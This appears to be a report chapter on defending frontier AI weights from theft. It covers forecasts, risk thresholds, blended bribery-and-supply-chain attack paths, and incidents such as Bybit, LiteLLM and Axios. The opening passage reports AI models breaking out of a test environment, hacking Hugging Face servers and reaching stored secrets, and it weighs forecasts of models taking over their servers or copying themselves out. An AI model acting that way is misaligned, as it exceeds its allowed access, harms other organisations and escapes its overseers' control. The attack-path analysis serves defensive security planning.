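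Dean seems to have underestimated how soon AI systems would break into computers on their own. For December 2026, Dean gave the leading developer's best model a 1% chance of being able to take over enough of its own servers to run unmonitored work, and less than a 1% chance of being able to copy itself out. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). That company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, announced the attack days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets (International Business Times, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules*).

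The incident may not meet either of Dean's definitions, but it comes close enough to make 1% look too low. AI also seems to have become skilled at hacking sooner than Dean expected. He predicted that models in December 2026 would complete half of the tasks that take five top hackers five hours, or 25 person-hours of work. By May, a model had finished AISI's 20-hour simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, though there were no defenders to stop it.

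AI progress in general has been slower than in the scenario. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put it at about 65% of the predicted pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later raised the estimate to 70–90%. If the theft depends on general progress, the later estimate would delay it from early 2027 to between about April and November 2027.

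### Other forecasts of theft

A question in *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether anyone would steal or leak a frontier lab's weights before 2030. The median answer was 65%, from only six forecasters. Over five years, that implies about 0.21 thefts or leaks a year across all the labs. If five labs shared the risk equally, each would have about a 4% chance of a theft or leak per year. Observing 20 developer-years without a theft or leak could not rule out a rate that high.

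Two newer forecasts are narrower. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that it would be confirmed by the end of 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face incident took any OpenAI weights. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. It gives no probability, so even once the outcome is known, readers won't be able to judge whether the prediction was suitably confident.

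### Turning a probability into a requirement

AI companies' safety policies contain almost no probabilities of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. No company stated the risk it would accept as a severity multiplied by a probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

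Ten of the twelve companies scored zero on numerical security thresholds. Anthropic scored 10%, and Google DeepMind scored 50% for tying its models' capabilities to RAND's security levels. The 50% may be too high, since RAND defines its levels by what a system can "likely" stop. The Emirati company G42 scored 90% on security thresholds stated in words, partly for promising to make theft "highly unlikely," which could mean a 1% chance or a 15% chance.

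The review assesses only what companies have written down, and a company with a vague policy may still have strong security. Its benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos, one of the review's authors, led that proposal.

An informal standard for the highest level of security requires that a top-priority state effort to steal the weights fail 80% to 90% of the time over two years. If the risk is constant, this allows a yearly chance of theft of about 5% to 11%. Some security specialists doubt that any developer could meet this standard for a file in daily use. Dean's level 5 sets a higher figure, 95%, but for only two months. A developer that just met it in each of twelve successive two-month periods would have a 54% chance of keeping its weights for two years, assuming the periods were independent.

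A requirement also has to specify whether its limit on the probability of compromise applies to each attacker or to all of them combined. If three states each make an independent effort that has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 73%. To keep the chance that at least one succeeds at 10%, Company A would have to limit each state's chance of success to about 3.4%.

The company can then divide the total among the attack paths. With a limit of 5% a year, it might allow 2% for bribery, 2% for the supplier route and 1% for a remote break-in. The chance that at least one path works cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances, so the limit holds even if the paths share weaknesses.

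Company A would need about 300 failed attempts to show that a path has less than a 1% chance of success. It could instead place three controls on the path, each letting through at most 20% of the attempts that reach it. Together they would let through at most 0.8%. Fourteen failed attempts against each control would support the 20% figure at 95% confidence, so the company would need 42 attempts instead of 300. The 0.8% figure holds only if the controls fail independently, which testing them separately can't show. Confidence that all three controls meet the 20% limit is also lower, at about 86%.

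### Whether the numbers inform or only look precise

Supporters of FAIR argue that the usual alternative, rating risks as red, yellow or green, is worse. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* reports that the Swiss telecom company's security team found such ratings biased and ambiguous because nobody had defined what "red" or "high" meant. When an analyst writes "5% a year," colleagues can at least see what they disagree about.

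Critics quoted in *Modelling cyber risk* reply that the results are still guesswork. Banks see fraudulent emails every day, but they have little data on how often to expect the large thefts that matter most, because those are rare. AI developers have even less data. The Open Group itself warns that an overly narrow estimate can make an analysis look more rigorous than it is.

The dispute is partly about whether people can learn to make such estimates. An analyst is *well calibrated* if about 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value. The Open Group recommends a training exercise in which the analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value lies in their range and winning $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel isn't 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

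A short test can expose serious overconfidence. An analyst whose ranges contain the true value only half the time has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. But the practice questions cover things like the wingspan of a Boeing 787, and someone who does well on them may still be poor at predicting thefts.

Forecasts of AI capabilities have a better record, because researchers publish new results every month. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* cites a prediction from early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year, and says it was largely right. Nobody can test a theft forecast that way, because there are too few known thefts and an undetected theft would make a forecast of no theft look correct. Company A could test its analysts' forecasts of more frequent events, such as how many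 employees will report a fake phishing email or how far a red team will get. Good results would support the analysts' estimates of how well the company's defenses work, but not their estimates of how often a state will attack.

The Open Group suggests judging an estimate by whether more precision would change the decision. Company A's simulated range runs from one theft every 84 years to one every 14 months. That is precise enough to justify a control that halves the chance of success for $1 million a year, because the control would pay for itself anywhere in the range. If it cost $10 million a year, it would pay for itself only if thefts happened more often than about once every 22 years, so the company would need a better estimate before buying it. The range is also far too wide to show that the company meets a 5% yearly limit.

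## Attacks that combine cyber, human and supply-chain steps

Company A's attack tree has separate branches for bribery, a remote break-in and the supplier's software, but a thief can combine steps from more than one branch. A *blended attack* mixes cyber, human, physical or supply-chain steps.

In a blended attack, one step removes the obstacle that made another expensive. Step *b* therefore costs less after step *a* than it would alone, or *c*(*b* | *a*) < *c*(*b*). If a group bribes a technician and also hacks the supplier, but neither effort helps the other, it has paid for two separate attacks and has two chances of success.

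### Bribing a supplier's employee and a technician

Suppose a thief pays one of the supplier's employees $200,000 to insert code into the next update. The supplier's software already runs on the weight servers, so the code can read the weights without an engineer's login or a second approval. But it can't send them out quickly, because the cap on outbound data would stretch the copying over a year. The thief therefore pays a data center technician another $300,000 to plug a drive into a server and carry it out once the code has filled it. At 200 megabytes per second, filling the drive takes 83 minutes. (All figures for Company A are invented.)

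Neither recruit could steal the weights alone, because the technician who can enter the room can't read the file, and the inserted code that can read it can't get it past the cap. Together they cost $500,000, compared with $800,000 for the cheapest path in the original tree.

The original tree missed this path because its branches follow types of attack. Company A could instead divide the tree by what the thief has to achieve, which is to read the weights and then get them out. Four ways of reading and two ways out make eight paths:

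| How the thief reads the weights | Sent over the capped network ($2 million) | Carried out on a drive ($300,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe the supplier's employee ($200,000) | $2.2 million | $500,000 |
| Hack the supplier ($500,000) | $2.5 million | $800,000 |
| Break in remotely ($700,000) | $2.7 million | $1 million |
| Bribe engineers ($1.7 million) | $3.7 million | $2 million |

After the cap, an OC3 operation with $1 million could still afford three of the eight paths. Company A had believed, based on the original tree, that the cap raised the cost of the cheapest path to $2 million.

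Blended attacks are less reliable than their price suggests, because every extra recruit is another person who might talk. If each of the two recruits has a 30% chance of going to the police, and either report ends the operation, the thief succeeds at most 49% of the time. But a 49% chance of theft for half of OC3's budget is still far too high for Company A. The recruits may also be less likely to go to the police if they don't know what they are part of. The technician, for example, might believe that the drive holds maintenance logs.

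Even a group with few technical skills could probably use people to get around a technical obstacle, because the experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated spying through people as highly feasible for every tier of attacker.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a *cold wallet*, which keeps its keys offline, and several employees had to approve each transfer. They did this through software from an outside supplier, Safe. The attack went through five steps:

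1. *Human.* A developer at Safe fell for a social engineering attack, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, and the attackers took over the developer's computer. Heise's *Billion-dollar coup* dates this to February 4.
2. *Cyber.* The attackers stole session tokens, which are temporary keys, for Safe's account with Amazon's cloud service.
3. *Supply chain.* They added malicious code to Safe's web interface. As NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains, the interface worked normally except when Bybit was about to move money from its cold wallet.
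4. *Human.* Bybit's employees saw what looked like a routine internal transfer and approved it. They had actually approved a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet.
5. *Cyber.* The attackers emptied the wallet and spread the money across many others.

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a group linked to the North Korean state. Safe's preliminary account lacks some details because the attackers deleted their malware and the developer's command history.

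The attackers robbed Bybit by changing what several employees saw, which tricked them into using their keys for the theft. The attackers didn't need to steal the keys, and Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* points out that they didn't need a flaw in the wallet's own code either.

Adding approvers would not have helped if they all relied on the same altered screen. If there is a 1% chance that someone has altered the screen they share, and an altered screen fools everyone, the risk of a wrong approval is at least 1% however many approvers there are.

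Company A's second approval has the same weakness. If an attacker can disguise a request to read the weights as a request to read a log file, an honest engineer will approve it.

### From a security scanner to AI developers' suppliers

A breach in March 2026 reached AI developers through a chain of three other organizations. The chain included LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services, and Mercor, a startup that hires experts to produce training data. Mercor's clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

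The chain began when a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, report in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that LiteLLM's build system downloaded the compromised scanner because nobody had specified which version to use. They add that the scanner ran in the same environment as the release process, where it could read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. On March 24, the attackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes.

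Those versions collected passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that they were released on March 27 and that one of them ran every time Python started.

Mercor confirmed a security incident tied to LiteLLM, but how much data the thieves took is less certain. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and that the company did not immediately answer questions about this. The Next Web gives a total of about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers' own claims.

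The data may also have revealed how Mercor's clients select data, label it and train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated without pausing. A developer could lose research knowledge this way without an intruder entering its network, though these events don't prove that anyone obtained a training method. Company A's asset list already includes outside labelers as a place where training data is kept. The list should also record what the instructions to those labelers reveal about Company A's methods.

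The March attack also makes the attacker's cost harder to estimate. In *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, Ofonagoro (2026) reports that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. If the campaign had cost $250,000 (an invented figure), that would be about $100 per organization. Company A's tree assumes that a thief pays for the whole path to one target, but this kind of attacker can collect credentials in bulk and look for valuable ones afterwards.

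### The Axios attack and OpenAI

A week later, an attack that began by deceiving a person reached OpenAI directly. The attackers targeted the lead maintainer of Axios, a popular JavaScript library. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the maintainer describing how someone posing as a company founder made contact. The attackers had set up a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what the maintainer presumed were fake staff profiles. They then held a video meeting. Techzine reports that during the meeting the maintainer had to install what looked like a missing software component but was a program that gave the attackers remote access.

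The attackers used the maintainer's publishing account to release malicious versions of Axios on March 31. Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how one of the company's automated workflows downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The workflow had access to the certificate used to verify that Mac apps come from OpenAI. The company concluded that the malware probably hadn't stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the workflow ran its steps, but replaced it anyway. All users of its Mac apps had to update.

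A company with perfectly trained staff could still have run the malicious version, because the person who was tricked worked for neither OpenAI nor one of its paid suppliers.

### Models that include people and buildings

Some researchers have built models specifically for paths like these. Trajce Dimkov, Wolter Pieters and Pieter Hartel, of the University of Twente in the Netherlands, presented Portunes in 2010. It is a graph with three layers: places, objects (including people and computers) and data. The connections show what is inside what, such as a file on a drive that a technician is carrying in a server room. Rules specify who may enter each place or use each object. An attack is a sequence of allowed moves that leaves the data somewhere it shouldn't be.

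One example is the "road apple" attack, in which an employee brings an attacker's infected USB stick into a secure area and plugs it in. The door lock works as intended, since the employee is allowed in. An analyst who checked the building's rules and the computer's rules separately could find nothing wrong with either.

At Company A, the supplier's software is allowed to read the weights, a server is allowed to write to a drive, and a technician is allowed to enter and leave the room. A Portunes model would connect these three permissions into a path by which the weights could leave the building.

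TREsPASS, an EU-funded project that ran from 2012 to 2016, used such models to build what it called an attack navigator. The analyst maps an organization's buildings, staff, computers and rules. Software generates attack trees from the map, and other tools rank the paths for a particular attacker.

The models need evidence about how people behave. In a study of laptop theft at two universities, Dimkov and colleagues found that cameras and access control played a limited role in stopping thefts and that employees' awareness did the most. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. Of the employees who had not been warned about such requests, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37% of those who had.

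That is a large improvement for each employee, but a thief can ask more than one. If five employees decide independently and nobody raises the alarm, the chance that at least one hands over a key falls only from 99% to 90%. Company A should therefore train its staff to report odd requests as well as refuse them. An office key is also a much smaller request than a copy of the weights, so these percentages don't show how many technicians would take a bribe.

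Nuclear planners face a similar problem when a computer attack precedes an armed assault. The hypothetical plant, with the barrier behind its pump room door, stops 79% of assaults. If both of its sensors report to one computer, and the attackers have a 30% chance (an invented figure) of silencing that computer first, the plant stops only 0.7 × 79% ≈ 55% of assaults.

If the sensors reported to separate computers, each with an independent 30% chance of failure, each sensor would raise an alarm 63% of the time instead of 90%. At least one would raise an alarm 86% of the time. With guards who win 80% of the time, the plant would stop 69% of assaults. Separating the computers recovers more than half of the loss without better sensors or more guards.

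### Company A's case under each method

The table shows how the theft by the supplier's employee and the technician looks under each method.

| Method | What it represents | What it misses | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset list | The weights and their known copies | The supplier's employee and the drive | List everyone whose work affects a machine that holds a copy |
| Copying-time formula | A year over the network | 83 minutes onto a drive | Calculate the time for every way out |
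| RAND's scores | Bribery, supply chain attacks and physical access, each on its own | How much easier one becomes after another | Score combinations |
| Attack tree | Attacks within each branch | The path that joins the branches | Divide the tree by what the thief must achieve |
| Attack graph | The software's access to the weights | The bribes and the drive | Add both as hypothetical facts |
| Kill chain | The malicious update and the copying | The technician, who never uses the network | Put physical and human steps on the same timeline |
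| ATT&CK | Tampering with a supplier's software and copying to a drive | The recruitment of both people | Add RAND's human and physical vectors |
| Design basis threat | An attacker with help from insiders and influence over suppliers | How many accomplices, and where, unless the text specifies this | Require defense against one accomplice at a supplier and one on site together |
| Work factor | A price of $500,000 | The chance that a recruit reports the offer | State the chance of success at that price |
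| Probability estimate | The chance of each step | The effect of one step on the next | Estimate each step assuming the earlier ones worked |
| Portunes and TREsPASS | The whole path | People's real willingness to help | Use evidence from tests and past cases |

RAND's 38 attack vectors form 703 pairs, more than a panel could sensibly debate and score. Experts could start with the 36 pairs formed by RAND's nine categories of vector, and examine individual vectors only where a pair of categories looked dangerous.

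Estimating each step separately can greatly understate an attack's chance of success. An analyst might give the technician a 1% chance of stealing the weights, because technicians can't read them. Once the supplier's code is copying the weights to a drive, that chance might be 50%. If the code has a 10% chance of getting onto the servers, the attack has a 5% chance of success. Multiplying the 10% by the original 1% would give 0.1%, which is 50 times too low.

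Most of these repairs depend on someone thinking of the combination first. A security team that knows the network well may know little about who services the servers or how the supplier approves its updates. Company A should therefore have its network engineers, building managers and purchasing staff work together to draw the attack paths.

### Two-person rules that need two people

A two-person rule protects the weights only if an attacker can't act as both people. The October 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, its second that year, showed this. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key for an internal AI agent platform, which someone had accidentally published in May. The company removed the file containing the key but didn't revoke the key.

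On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and steal a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The attacker then used that access to get two engineers' tokens. Normally, one engineer had to start a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office had to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

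Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the malicious package was downloaded about 49,000 times. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the package's upload.

Keeping the office device might not have been enough, because the owner's token let the attacker change the rules. Company A could therefore require that no single account may both approve a full read of the weights and change the rule that requires approval. Testers could check this by starting with the most powerful administrator's account and trying to read a dummy file without anyone else's approval.

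The Bybit theft suggests also requiring each approver to see the request on a separate device, whose software comes from a different supplier than the software that made the request. The device should show the file's name and size as the server reports them. This would slow approvals and require the company to maintain two systems, so it makes sense for full reads of the weights but not for every file.

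Company A also needs a two-person rule in the server room, because its second approval for full reads doesn't stop the technician there. Thiergart and colleagues require two-person integrity for access to the areas that hold protected information. A thief would then have to bribe two technicians or trick one of them. If Company A chose each technician's partner at random from 19 colleagues, a thief who had bribed two technicians would have about a 5% chance of getting them paired on each visit by one of them. Over 20 such visits, the chance of at least one pairing would rise to 66%, so the company should also limit how often anyone needs to enter.

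### Separated duties and slower updates

The March attack on LiteLLM succeeded partly because a scanner that only needed to inspect code could also read the passwords for publishing it. Dholakia and Jaff planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments. Company A could separate people's duties in the same way. Technicians who handle the hardware would have no accounts on the weight servers, and engineers who install the supplier's updates would have no access to the server room. This would be less convenient, since a technician who found a faulty server at night would have to wake an engineer to restart its software.

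This is still necessary when updates are signed. After March, LiteLLM began work on signing its releases so users could verify their origin. In October, its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* describes malicious packages that came out of another open-source project's legitimate release pipeline. A bribed employee at Company A's supplier could also produce an update with a valid signature.

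Waiting before installing an update helps more against attacks that someone else will notice than against those aimed at a single company. OpenAI found that its exposure to the Axios attack came from a workflow that didn't fix the exact version of a component or require new packages to reach a minimum age. The malicious LiteLLM releases were online for about 40 minutes in March and about two hours in October, so a one-day wait would have avoided both. Waiting would probably do nothing against malicious code written only for Company A, because that code could behave normally everywhere else, as the altered wallet software did.

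Waiting also delays genuine security fixes, which attackers can now turn into working exploits within hours. Company A could let an engineer approve urgent fixes early, but a thief might then label a malicious update as urgent.

New rules also take time to reach every machine. After the Axios attack, OpenAI began introducing a minimum age for packages. In May, a different attack hit two employees' devices that didn't yet have the new settings, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, and OpenAI again had to replace its signing certificates. A requirement should therefore specify what share of machines must have a control and by what date.

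### Controls that don't fail together

Company A can find controls that share a weakness by listing the accounts, suppliers, people and machines that each control depends on. Any entry listed for more than one control is a possible common cause of failure. In October, such a list for LiteLLM's code would have included the owner's token beside nearly every protection. At Company A, the supplier's software might both write the server's access log and raise the alarm when someone connects a drive. Malicious code in that software could then keep the theft out of the log and suppress the alarm.

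A stronger measure is to encrypt the weights so that only the AI chip can decrypt them. The supplier's code and the technician's drive would then both get an unreadable file. Thiergart and colleagues call for chips that protect the weights even from a compromised server, but note that current commercial chips fall short. For example, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attacks. Current systems also can't stop a smaller version of a blended attack, in which an attacker leaks data by combining operations that are each authorized.

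Until such chips exist, Company A has to make each part of the path more expensive. Suppose a two-person rule in the server room raises the cost of carrying out a drive from $300,000 to $600,000. Suppose also that running the supplier's software under an account that can't read the weights adds $600,000 to either route through the supplier. The cheapest paths would then be:

| Controls | Cheapest path | Cost |
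|---|---|---|
| Outbound cap only | Supplier's employee and one technician | $500,000 |
| Cap and two-person rule | Supplier's employee and two technicians | $800,000 |
| Cap and restricted supplier account | Remote break-in and one technician | $1 million |
| Two-person rule and restricted account, without the cap | Remote break-in, with the weights sent over the network | $1 million |
| All three | Remote break-in and two technicians | $1.3 million |

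Company A needs all three measures to raise every path above its $1 million threshold. The cap did nothing to stop the technician, but without it the thief would go back to the network path.

If technicians spend 4,000 hours a year in the server room, paying a second person $100 an hour to accompany them costs $400,000. Restricting the supplier's account might require another engineer, at $500,000 a year, to do maintenance that the software used to do automatically. Together the two controls cost $900,000 a year, so at the earlier estimate of $450 million per theft, they would pay for themselves if they prevented one theft every 500 years. This calculation leaves out slower repairs and research, which could easily cost more than the salaries.
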